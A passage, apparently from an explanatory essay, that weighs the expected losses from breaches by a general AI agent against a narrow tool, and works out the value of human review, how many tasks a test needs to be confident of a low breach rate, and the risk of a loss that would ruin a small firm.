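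Human review may not change the result much. At one breach in 300,000 tasks, the general agent's average loss from breaches is $16.67 a task. In Anthropic's study, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Reviewers who stopped the same share of breaches would save about $2.27 a task, so review would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that.

A company also can't easily find out whether its agent is safe enough. By the earlier rule for tests with no failures, it would need about 1.2 million tasks without a breach to be 95% confident that the agent's breach rate was below one in 412,500. It would need fewer than 19,000 such tasks to show that the narrow tool breaks even. Either test works only if the company notices every breach, and about half of the organisations in Illumio's survey could not audit everything their agents did.

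The option with the higher average return can also carry a risk of a loss that the company could not survive. Suppose a small firm handles 50,000 tasks a year, and breaches occur at a rate of one per 500,000 tasks. The general agent would earn the firm an average of $500,000 a year, compared with $395,000 for the narrow tool, but with a nearly 10% chance each year of losing $5 million. If that loss would bankrupt the firm, it could reasonably choose the narrow tool and give up the extra $105,000.
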